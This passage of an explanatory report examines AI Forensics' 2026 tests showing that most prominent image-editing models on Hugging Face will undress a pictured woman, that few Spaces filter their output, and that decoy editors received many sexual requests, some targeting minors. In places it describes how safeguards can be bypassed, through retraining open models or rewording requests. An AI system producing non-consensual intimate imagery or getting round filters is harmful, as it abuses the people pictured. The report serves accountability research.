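# AI Forensics' July 2026 tests of Hugging Face image-editing tools for nudification

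## What is Hugging Face, and what did AI Forensics set out to test?

In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics reported that most of the prominent image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish and run AI models, would undress the person in a picture on request, and that the site had very few safeguards against this. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, found that seven of nine models returned an undressed version of their test picture, an AI-generated image of a woman. Only 3% of the hosted apps whose code they reviewed checked the images they produced. For a week, the researchers also hosted their own image editors, which answered every request with an error message. Of those requests, 73% were sexual, and some concerned children.

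Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real, identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. An image counts even if nobody but its maker sees it. Ding and colleagues (2026) class AI-generated NCII as a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers creating such images, distributing them and threatening to do either. Nudification is one way of making NCII, in which AI turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or partly nude one. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, whether or not it is AI-generated and regardless of consent.

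NCII differs from other explicit pictures in that a viewer could recognise the person. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up note from AI Forensics, point out that software for detecting NCII therefore has to check whether the output preserves the face in the original photo, as well as whether it is explicit. The test of the nine models measured whether they could produce NCII, but by this definition it produced none, since the woman in the picture does not exist.

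### Models, Spaces and who controls them

Hugging Face's main site, the Hub, is an online library of AI models, datasets and apps called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin counted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now lists more than 3 million models and 2 million Spaces. A model is a trained network, published as files that others can download and run. A Space is hosted on Hugging Face and lets anyone run a model in the browser. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, explains in its public guide *Hugging Face* that running a model through the company's software library requires installing Python and doing some basic coding, while most Spaces require neither.

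What a Space will do depends partly on the model's developer, who chooses the training pictures, decides on any further training and sets the licence, but may never hear of the Spaces that use the model. The Space author, who can be a company or one hobbyist, picks a model and writes the code around it, including any check that runs before or after the model. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the author also chooses whether the Space is public, protected or private. Anyone can read and copy the code of a public Space. A protected Space hides its code but lets anyone use the app, and a private Space hides both from outsiders. Outsiders can therefore only carry out a code review like AI Forensics' on public Spaces.

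Hugging Face stores the code, builds the app from it and supplies the hardware that generates the picture, though it did not train the model or write the app. Image generation needs graphics processors, and the company runs a shared pool of them that visitors to many Spaces can use for free. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* documentation lists a daily allowance of two minutes of processor time for someone without an account and five minutes for someone with a free one.

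### How an editing model turns a photo and a sentence into a new picture

*Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the task as taking a source image and a written instruction and producing an edited image. Several designs can do this. Many current editors use a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise.

1. An encoder compresses the source picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a second encoder turns the instruction into numbers too.
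2. The program fills another grid of the same kind with random noise.
3. A network estimates how much of that grid is noise, using the instruction and the source picture as guides, and the program takes some of the noise away. It repeats this many times.
4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full picture.

The network acquires this ability in training. The developer takes the grid of a finished picture, $z_0$, and mixes in a known amount of random noise, $\epsilon$:

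$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture is left at that step. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, then has to guess the noise from the spoiled grid and the guidance $c$, and training adjusts it to make the average squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

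Developers usually build an image editor by adapting a model that already makes pictures from text, rather than training one from scratch. *VIBE* (2026), a paper on one compact editor, describes this approach, which used about 15 million training examples in its case to adapt the model to accept a source picture as well. An editor built this way starts with whatever the older model had learned about bodies, clothes and skin.

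The second formula measures only how well the model guesses the noise. It doesn't account for whether anyone should make the picture. A chatbot can decline a request in words, but a diffusion model on its own can only return pictures. To block certain edits, someone has to train the model to fail at them or put a filter around it.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often four image-editing systems blocked harmful edits. They sent each system 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction, covering eleven kinds of risk, including sexual content. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the edits with a harmful purpose and OpenAI's image model blocked 81.6%. An openly available model that the researchers ran on their own machine, with no filter, returned a picture for all 5,940 pairs. The same developer's commercial service, built on that open model, blocked 7.2% of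 the harmful edits, which suggests that the software around the model did the blocking. The researchers recorded whether a picture came back but did not check what it showed, as a test of nudification would have to, so some of the permitted edits may have come out harmless.

Nudification requires no unusual capability from an image-editing model. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for defences against nudification, describes the usual technique as a form of inpainting, in which the model redraws one region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. In this case, it redraws the body and keeps the real person's face and the surroundings. The model invents the nude body, since the photo doesn't show what is under the clothes.

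### Where a safeguard can sit

| Place | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model's developer | Leaves out pictures that would teach the model to make abusive imagery |
| The model | Model's developer | Uses further training to make the model fail at prohibited edits |
| Input moderation | Space author | Checks the user's text or picture before the model runs |
| Output moderation | Space author | Checks the generated picture before the user sees it |
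| Platform rules | Hugging Face | Ban certain content and allow the company to remove it or close accounts |

A single developer can work at several of these places. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes image models, described filtering known CSAM out of its training data with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works against online abuse. It then trains its models further to suppress certain concepts, both when generating images from text and when editing uploaded photos. The paper on *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), an editing model, likewise reports safety training aimed at both NCII and CSAM. Black Forest Labs also supplies filters with its open models. The licences for the most capable of these models require anyone who deploys them to use filters, but this works only if the Space author obeys the licence.

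None of these safeguards is reliable once a model's files are public. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, found that open models dominated there, and noted that anyone can download such a model, retrain it on their own pictures and run it without a filter. Retraining may also remove safeguards the developer trained into the model. A determined user with the skill and equipment can get around a filter in a Space this way, but Spaces serve people who have neither, and for them the filter may be the only obstacle.

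Input moderation is difficult partly because the risk can lie in the text, the picture or the combination of the two. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini and OpenAI's model mostly reacted to the text. When given an unsafe picture and a bland instruction, such as to improve the quality, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests respectively. In nudification requests, the photo is usually ordinary and the instruction reveals the purpose, so even a simple text filter should catch a fair share of them, at least until users learn to phrase them differently.

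### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy restricts sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent," as well as "underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors." This wording comes from *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) devotes a section to consent as a core value, with particular attention to how people's identities appear in what users make.

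Another clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which records a copy captured in August 2026. ConductAtlas labels a clause of this kind as one for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. It also does not mention intimate images of adults. For those, the wording above covers sexual content made without consent, but it is less clear what it requires of a Space author whose general-purpose editor can make such content.

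When users break its policy, Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, questioned whether it uses these powers enough before AI Forensics did. Its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of hosted models built to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, and judged that all of them broke the policy.

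### AI Forensics and its three questions

Claudio Agosti, Marc Faddoul and Salvatore Romano founded AI Forensics in 2021. According to its *About us* page, the organisation grew partly out of Tracking Exposed, a project Agosti started in 2016 to study the algorithms of platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. AI Forensics works from Paris, with staff across Europe. Companies rarely hand over the data it wants, so it collects its own by scraping public content or imitating users.

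AI Forensics is an advocate as well as an auditor. Its director, Faddoul, told the German news site netzpolitik.org that the group takes its findings to regulators to help them enforce the law, and that regulators sometimes commission work from it (Ströbele Romero, *We can have retaliation against us*). Its best-known earlier study of sexualised images, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), collected 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made around the turn of the year, and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. A single operator runs Grok, but responsibility on Hugging Face is spread over developers, Space authors and the platform, which makes it harder to say who should have done what.

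Paul Bouchaud did the research for the Hugging Face report and wrote it with Silvia Semenzin, a fellow researcher at AI Forensics. Bouchaud studied algorithmic auditing, the testing of platforms' systems from outside, as a doctoral researcher at the School of Advanced Studies in Social Sciences in Paris, according to the Tech Policy Press contributor profile *Paul Bouchaud*.

AI Forensics is concerned with intimate imagery of real, identifiable people who did not agree to it, and wants better moderation. It takes no position against pornography or erotic material and accepts that people can make AI-generated sexual content legitimately and with consent, though it mentions worries about copyright and about the people whose pictures went into the training data. It does not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the images, and it draws no legal conclusions.

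AI Forensics' project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) is blunter, charging Hugging Face with "helping users compare, benchmark and optimize" tools that make NCII. The charge is based on Hugging Face posts in which users compare undressing services on price, how well they preserve the face, and other criteria. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe such posts but do not count them, so this charge has much less evidence behind it than the findings of the three studies.

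Bouchaud and Semenzin first had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces to check for safeguards. They acknowledge that missing safeguards would matter little if the underlying models could not produce explicit pictures, so they next tested what nine of those models could do. Finally, they wanted to know whether people use image editors on Hugging Face for this purpose. No dataset of real users' requests existed, so they built one by running decoy Spaces, which were image editors that logged what people asked for and always returned an error.

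## How were the nine models tested, and how many complied?

Seven of the nine models complied, each returning an undressed version of the test picture. Because one plain request was enough, the test is strong evidence of what those seven can do, but much weaker evidence about the other two or about image editors on Hugging Face in general.

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran the test in four steps:

1. They took the "Image Editing" category of Spaces as it stood on 25 June 2026, in Hugging Face's default order, which puts the most "relevant" Spaces first.
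2. They identified the models behind the Spaces at the top of that order, and reported on nine.
3. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and the same six-word prompt, which asked for her topless with her pose and face unchanged.
4. They looked at the results themselves and judged whether the model had undressed her.

AI Forensics did not disguise the request or use any trick to get round a safeguard. The prompt did not mention consent. A woman editing her own photo could send the same six words, so a model had no way to tell whether the person pictured had agreed. The test therefore measured whether a model would undress the person in a picture when asked.

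The researchers used an AI-generated picture of a woman to minimise harm. It was probably a fair stand-in for a real photo, as there is some evidence that image editors don't allow a larger share of edits to AI-generated pictures. Yang and colleagues tested four editing systems on equal numbers of AI-generated and human-made pictures. For three of the systems, the share of edits that went through differed by less than two percentage points between the two kinds. The fourth let through a slightly smaller share of edits to AI-generated pictures. However, Yang and colleagues did not test undressing specifically.

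### "Relevant" does not mean "most popular"

Much of the coverage got the selection slightly wrong. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* and Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* both call the tools the "most popular". Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* for the French technology site Clubic, calls them the most used. AI Forensics probably contributed to this, since its own project page refers to the "most widely used" Spaces. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan came closer when she called them "highly ranked" in a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

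Bouchaud and Semenzin do not explain how Hugging Face calculates relevance, and they give no figures for visits or users. The ranking may well take popularity into account, in which case the nine models would include some of the most popular, but the test does not establish this. For their code review, the researchers instead picked the Spaces with the most likes, a direct but rough measure of popularity. Because the two studies chose Spaces differently, the Spaces behind the nine models may not be among those whose code they reviewed.

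The ranking does show how prominent these models were. Someone who opened the image-editing category that day and kept the default order would have seen Spaces running them first. That matters for a tool that takes no skill to misuse, because people don't have to search for it.

### Did the researchers test models or Spaces?

Accounts differ on whether the researchers tested models or Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe prompting "the model" and count "the top nine models", while Hassan's letter and Engadget's article describe a test of Spaces. Bouchaud also told WIRED, as quoted by The Next Web, that most of the tested Spaces "can be used for generating nonconsensual intimate images". Bouchaud and Faddoul later summed up the July publication as an analysis of Spaces that could produce such images.

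The published method does not specify how the researchers ran each model. They could have typed the prompt into each Space, used another service that runs the same model, or run the model's files on their own machine. A filter in the Space would have affected only the first of these.

A filter can make a large difference. The open model that Yang and colleagues ran without one blocked no edits, while its developer's commercial service blocked 61.9% of the requests that included an unsafe sexual picture. If AI Forensics ran the models outside their Spaces, the result could overstate how often those Spaces would have complied, but only slightly at most, because the code review found hardly any Spaces with a filter.

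The share of Spaces that could undress someone may differ from the 78% of models that complied (seven of nine), because several Spaces can run the same model and one Space can offer a choice of models. The share would be higher if the seven models that complied powered most of the top Spaces, and lower if the other two did. AI Forensics' capability scan, an automatic test for NCII built in August, queried Spaces directly and found several that could undress people.

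### The two models that did not comply

The report's text does not name the nine models, give a result for each one, or describe what the other two returned. The possibilities for those two have very different implications.

| Possible explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A filter around the model blocked the request | The safeguard worked, but the model itself may still be capable |
| The developer had trained the model to fail at such edits | The safeguard comes with the model's files, though retraining may remove it |
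| The model misread the instruction or edited the picture badly | There was no safeguard, and another wording might succeed |
| The software crashed or timed out | The attempt says nothing about the model |

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) also point out in *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and pictures, that a model can score well on safety simply because it is bad at following instructions. If a model could make a harmless edit of similar difficulty, such as changing the colour of the woman's shirt, but did not undress her, it would be more likely to have a safeguard. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report a check of this kind, so their results do not show that the two remaining models are safe or that they refused.

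### What one prompt and one picture can show

A single success is enough to prove that a model can do something, so further attempts with the seven models that complied could only have shown how often they comply. Seven is also a minimum, because the researchers did not try to get round safeguards, and more attempts or different wordings could have raised the number but not lowered it.

A single failure proves much less. Image generation starts from random noise, so the same picture and prompt can give different results on different runs. Suppose a model complies with a fraction $q$ of such requests, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is

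$$(1-q)^k$$

Bouchaud and Semenzin do not mention repeated runs. A model that complies half the time has a 50% chance of looking safe in a single attempt. A tester would need 29 failures to comply in a row to rule out a compliance rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

The wording of a request can also affect whether it is blocked. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's image model two harmful instructions that an automatic text checker had scored as equally risky. The model's service blocked every request with the first instruction but let through 33% of those with the second. They suspected that the service was reacting to particular words. A tester who tried only the first instruction would have thought the safeguard much more effective than it was.

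The test used a single picture, so it did not cover men, groups, or people of different ages and builds. The prompt asked for toplessness rather than full nudity or a sexual act. It also asked for the same face, but the researchers do not report measuring how well the edits preserved it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models can undress someone than that the person would still be recognisable.

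### How far does seven of nine reach?

Seven of nine is 78%, but nine is a very small number from which to estimate a percentage. Imagine for a moment that the researchers had drawn the nine models at random from all the image editors on Hugging Face. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true shares that would fit the result reasonably well. It includes every share $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed share $\hat{p}$:

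$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the range:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p}=7/9$ and $n=9$, this comes to 0.695 ± 0.242, or about 45% to 94%. The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would give 51% to 105%, which has an impossible upper limit. Even if the nine models had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with anywhere from slightly under half to nearly all image editors complying.

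However, the nine models came from the top of a ranking, not from a random sample, and the interval does not account for that. Prominent models may be better at editing than obscure ones, and so more likely to succeed at this edit. But Hugging Face also hosts models built specifically for undressing, and some of these may sit far down the ranking. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the test gives no usable estimate for the platform as a whole.

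Several of the nine models may also have been adapted from the same older model, and models related in this way tend to succeed or fail together. If so, the test provides less independent evidence than a test of nine unrelated models would.

None of this weakens the narrower finding about whether prominent image-editing models on Hugging Face would undress someone in June 2026. The researchers did not need to sample for that question, because they tested the top models.

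### Nobody tested a picture of a child

Some accounts give the impression that the researchers had the models undress children. One example is the headline of Puri's (2026) article for the International Business Times UK, *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Another is the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its explanation, labelled "AI generated", lists images of minors among the sexualised content that seven of nine tools produced. The OECD says the database does not represent its official views.

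The test used only one picture, an AI-generated image of a woman. The figures on children come from a separate study of users' requests to decoy Spaces, which never produced a picture. Engadget and The Next Web both distinguish between the two studies.

In her letter, Hassan reports the figures on users' requests correctly, but she also writes, citing WIRED, that people have used tools on Hugging Face to generate sexual content depicting children. That may have happened, but none of AI Forensics' three studies recorded such a picture.

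It is unknown whether the seven models would also have undressed a child. Some developers train their models specifically against CSAM, so a model that undresses an adult might fail when the picture shows a child, but it might also comply just as readily. Researchers cannot easily test this, because producing such an image is a crime in many countries, even for research.

### Would Gemini or ChatGPT have refused?

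The Next Web contrasts the Hugging Face models with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it says refuse this kind of request, but it cites no test. AI Forensics tested neither for *Unmoderated by Design*, and its earlier Grok study covered only that chatbot.

Reuters compared Grok with other models more directly in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another in January 2026. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it the subjects had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when the reporters tried again later that month. The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and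 Meta's Llama, which all declined to produce images.

Unlike AI Forensics, the reporters did not ask for full nudity, which should have made their requests easier to accept. But they described the edits as non-consensual, which gave the chatbots an obvious reason to decline. AI Forensics' prompt did not say this, but it explicitly asked for nudity, which filters are generally good at catching. Gemini and ChatGPT would probably have refused AI Forensics' prompt, but the Reuters test does not prove this.

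Larger studies suggest that Gemini and OpenAI's model block most harmful edits but miss a fair number. In one part of their study, Yang and colleagues used 200 ordinary photos, the kind usually used for nudification. Gemini blocked 88.8% of the edits with a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's model blocked 68.5%. The instructions were for unsafe content in general rather than for undressing.

Lee and colleagues used a harder test, pairing pictures and instructions that each looked harmless but together made a harmful request. On image editing, GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 29.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%. The eight open models that could do the task ranged from 36.2% to 57.4%, so Gemini did no better than many of them. However, the closed models were relatively robust on sexual content, and AI Forensics' request was direct. Both studies used image models from 2025, and newer versions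 may behave differently.

Lee and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 and Gemini refused to make a picture, the surrounding system always blocked the request, and the model itself never produced a written refusal. This fits with Yang and colleagues' results. Much of the gap between mainstream tools and the models on Hugging Face therefore seems to come from software that an operator adds, and that a Space author could add too.

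An operator can also choose weak safeguards, as with Grok. It complied with most of the reporters' requests, including 82% in the first round. That figure is not comparable to AI Forensics' 78%, because it is a share of attempts on one tool rather than a share of models. Grok displayed a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not comply. In other cases it returned an error, nothing, or a picture of somebody else, and the reporters could not always tell whether it had refused.

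## How many hosted apps had any moderation?

Bouchaud and Semenzin found code for moderating outputs in 3% of the Spaces they reviewed, and code for moderating inputs in none. This is good evidence that Space authors rarely add safeguards themselves, but weaker evidence about how many Spaces would block an abusive request, because a Space can also rely on safeguards that don't appear in its code.

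The review had three steps:

1. On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks, taking up to 100 per task.
2. They kept the Spaces that output images or video.
3. They had GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, read the source code of each one and determine whether it contained input or output moderation.

Senator Hassan wrote in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee that nearly 500 Spaces were reviewed. At that total, 3% would be about 15 Spaces, or between 12 and 17 allowing for rounding.

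The figure describes what Space authors did, but The Next Web treats it as Hugging Face's own enforcement rate, writing that the company enforces its policy "on just 3% of the tools". AI Forensics did not measure how often the company removes content or closes accounts. Any Spaces the company had removed before 25 June would be missing from the sample, which included only Spaces that were still online. A Space without a filter also does not clearly break the policy.

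### How the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker works

The few Spaces that checked their output typically used the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker. This is a free filter for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models first released in 2022. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the official description of an early version, warns that the training data contains adult material and that products should not use the model without additional safety mechanisms.

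*DiffGuard* (2024), a paper on an alternative filter that checks text, describes how the Safety Checker works:

1. A network called CLIP converts the generated picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows.
2. The program compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents a sensitive concept.
3. If the picture is too similar to any of the 17, the program replaces it with a black image.

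The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a picture with vector $x$ and a stored concept with vector $c_i$, the program blocks the picture if, for any $i$,

$$\frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > \tau_i$$

The left side is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Each concept has its own threshold, $\tau_i$, and lowering it catches more explicit pictures but also blocks more harmless ones.

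The checker's files contain the vectors but not the names of the concepts, so a Space author can't easily tell exactly what the filter covers. *UnsafeBench*, a 2024 study of image filters by Qu, Shen and colleagues, counts 20 concepts rather than 17 and gives "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples.

An author can choose what happens after a match. In the example code that Bouchaud and Semenzin reproduce, the user gets a message suggesting they try another idea.

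The checker examines the finished picture, so the wording and language of the user's request don't matter. A list of banned words would be much easier to get around. However, the checker never compares the result with the uploaded photo, so it treats a nude of an invented person the same as a nudified photo of a real one. This is acceptable for an author who is happy to block all nudity, but one who wants to allow consensual sexual images while blocking NCII needs an additional safeguard.

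A nudity filter can also miss abuse that involves no nudity. Bouchaud and Faddoul mention that some users of the decoy Spaces wanted women placed in sexualised poses with their clothes on.

### How reliable is the checker?

Researchers have criticized the checker since the year Stable Diffusion came out. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) found that the checker was unreliable on sexual content, and cited earlier work showing that it ignored violence and gore. The checker also blocked harmless pictures, including some generated for the term "System Clock". In total, it blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the dataset.

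The checker's high false positive rate is also why *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on making image models produce less inappropriate content, used other tools to label explicit pictures automatically. A Space author might leave the checker off for the same reason, since false alarms annoy people who ask for ordinary pictures.

In 2024, Qu and colleagues tested the checker and seven other classifiers on about 10,000 pictures that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The classifiers did relatively well on sexual content, with an average F1 score close to 0.8. F1 combines the share of unsafe pictures that a classifier catches with the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, and a perfect score is 1. Some classifiers trained only on real photos did worse on AI-generated pictures, the only kind that a filter in an image-generating Space has to check.

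None of these studies tested the checker on photos edited to make people appear nude, so how many of those it would catch is unknown. It would probably stop a good share of them, because it was built to detect nudity. The 3% is therefore the share of Spaces that had a filter, whether or not it reliably blocked nudification.

### Could the true share be much higher than 3%?

The biggest gap in the code review is that some safeguards are outside the code. A Space can send the user's request to a company's online service and display the result instead of running a model itself, and that service may have its own filter. If a Space sent its requests to Gemini, for instance, Google's filters would block most harmful edits, but the Space's code might show no moderation. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how many Spaces worked this way. If many did, the share with some effective safeguard could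 be well above 3%.

A developer can also train a model to fail at abusive edits, and that safeguard would not show up in a Space's code either. This matters less for the prominent image editors, because seven of the nine models AI Forensics tested undressed the woman in the picture. It could matter more for the other kinds of Space in the sample, whose models nobody tested.

A filter that Hugging Face applied to every Space would also not show up in the code. There is little reason to think one existed, because the company has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform is not technically possible.

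The language model that read the code could have made mistakes. AI Forensics acknowledges that misclassification is possible, but gives no error rate for GLM-5.2 and does not mention checking its answers by hand. Suppose it recognises a fraction $s$ of the Spaces that have moderation, and wrongly credits a fraction $f$ of those that don't. If the true share with moderation is $p$, the share it reports will be

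$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the model never labeled an unmoderated Space as moderated but missed half of the moderated ones, its 3% figure would mean a true share of 6%. It would have to miss nine in ten for the true share to be 30%. If it instead caught every moderated Space but mislabeled 1% of the unmoderated ones, the true share would be only about 2%.

A capable model seems unlikely to miss nine in ten calls to a nudity filter, because such calls are easy to recognise. It could more easily miss a filter that the code never mentions. Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running image models, includes the Safety Checker and can run it without any instruction from the Space author. The sample code on CompVis' model card loads Stable Diffusion and makes a picture in a few lines, without mentioning the checker. A Space built from those lines could moderate its output without a reader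 of its code noticing. This probably affects only Spaces that run older Stable Diffusion models, so it is unlikely to account for a large share of the sample.

The finding that no Space moderated its input is easier to disprove, since a single overlooked list of banned words would make it false. But it would make no practical difference if a handful of Spaces did moderate input.

### How much does the review reveal about photo editors?

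The sample covers many kinds of tool, some of which have little to do with nudification. For example, a Space that only generates images from text can produce pornography, but it can't undress the person in a photo because it doesn't accept photos. Bouchaud and Semenzin give no separate figure for image editors, so the share of those with moderation could be higher or lower than 3%.

The mix of tasks could make the 3% misleading as a figure for photo editors, but most of the popular ones would still have lacked moderation in their code. Each task contributed at most 100 Spaces. If image editing was one of the 14 tasks and filled its quota, and all of the 15 or so moderated Spaces were image editors, only about 15% of the image editors would have had a filter in their code.

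Of these problems, only outside services could substantially change the conclusion, and only about what Spaces would do in practice. Finding that out requires sending requests to the Spaces and checking what they return.

### A live test of face-swap apps

*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested face-swap phone apps in this way. These apps put the face from one picture onto the body in another. People mostly use them for jokes, but anyone who supplies a picture of a nude body can use one to make NCII.

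The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They could test only 155. To qualify, an app had to let the user upload both the face and the body. Many of the other apps had no face-swap feature, offered only the developer's own pictures as bodies, had disappeared from the store or did not work.

The researchers tested each app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair combined the face of a clothed person with a nude body. The pairs covered a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. If an app returned a vague error, the researchers tried again with clothed pictures only. If that swap worked, they counted the app as having blocked the nude picture, and if it failed, they excluded the app as broken. AI Forensics reports no such check in its test of the nine models.

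| Result | Apple | Google | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 of 155 (70%) |
| Blocked some but not all | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

70% of the apps had no working barrier to nude face swaps. Some displayed a warning against explicit material but made the picture anyway. Another 16 apps blocked only some of the swaps. Eleven of these failed on just one picture pair, and in eight of the 11 that pair showed a person with dark skin.

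About 30% of the face-swap apps blocked at least one nude swap, ten times the share of Spaces with moderation in their code. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Daffalla and colleagues would have detected a safeguard anywhere, including in an outside service, while Bouchaud and Semenzin could find only what the code contained. Nude swaps are also easier to block, because the user uploads a picture that is already nude and the app can reject it before processing, whereas the photo uploaded for nudification is usually innocuous.

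Some of the difference may still be real. The app stores host mostly commercial products and review them, whereas a Space can be one person's hobby project. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent users from making prohibited material, while Apple has no specific rule like this. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Google's store had fewer unsafe apps. The difference between the stores was statistically significant, but it could also have come from the kinds of developer each store attracts. Google's rule isn't enough on its own, since 59% of the apps in its store allowed every nude swap.

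Of the 155 apps, 106 had terms of service, and many of these prohibited explicit, abusive or illegal content. Apps with such prohibitions were not detectably more likely to have a filter than the others. Hugging Face itself bans sexual content made without consent, but almost none of its most-liked Spaces have filters in their code.

Apps with more installs in Google's store or more ratings in Apple's were neither safer nor less safe than others. If the same is true of Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin would have found moderation in a similar share of less popular ones. That is only a guess, because nobody has published a comparable review of the many Spaces with few likes.

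## What did users ask the image editors to do?

Bouchaud and Semenzin logged 1,081 requests in a week, and about 61% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture. About 53 of these sexual requests targeted minors. This is strong evidence that people try to use image editors on Hugging Face for nudification, but much weaker evidence about what share of the site's image editing is sexual. It also doesn't show how many people made the requests.

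### How the decoy Spaces worked

The decoy Spaces looked like ordinary image editors. Visitors could upload a picture and type an instruction, but the decoys returned only errors. The researchers did not market them as tools for adult content. The decoys displayed a notice against submitting personal information or anything users did not hold the rights to. They did not store account names, internet addresses or device identifiers.

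WIRED reported that the researchers tracked more than 1,000 prompts and images. The text alone often doesn't identify the subject of a request, since the same few words could accompany a photo of an adult, a child or a mannequin.

Bouchaud and Semenzin classified the requests with Gemma 4, an open Google model that can interpret images and text together, to limit how much of this material their team had to see. They checked some of its answers by hand but do not report how many, or how often the model was wrong. This omission probably matters little for the broad categories, because most requests to undress someone are blunt, but it matters more for judging whether a person in a photo is 17 or 19.

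AI Forensics also doesn't give the number of decoys or the dates of the week. The decoys together received about 113 sexual requests a day, but readers can't work out how many a typical Space received.

### From 1,081 requests to the published percentages

The requests came in 33 languages. Bouchaud and Semenzin published the total and some percentages, so the other counts below are approximate figures calculated from these. The percentages are easy to misread because they have different bases.

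| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, without duplicates | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The person shown was a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involved a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

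Engadget wrote that 83% of "the requests" sought to undress the person in the picture. Taken literally, that would be almost 900 requests instead of 655. Engadget also didn't mention that the category includes other ways of sexualising someone.

The roughly 292 non-sexual requests were for everyday jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. About 134 others were sexual but were not meant to sexualise the person shown. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not describe this group, which could include requests for explicit pictures of invented people.

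Many users asked for more than nudity, and some wanted the person shown in sexual acts, often in degrading ways. Semenzin told WIRED that image-based abuse is broader than explicit pictures and can include removing a Muslim woman's hijab.

In their August technical note, Bouchaud and Faddoul write that 96% of the requests for NCII concerned people who are not public figures. This may restate the 3.6% figure, or it may be a separate calculation that covers only requests to sexualise someone. Either way, a safeguard that protected only public figures would have missed nearly all of these requests.

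### Requests that targeted minors

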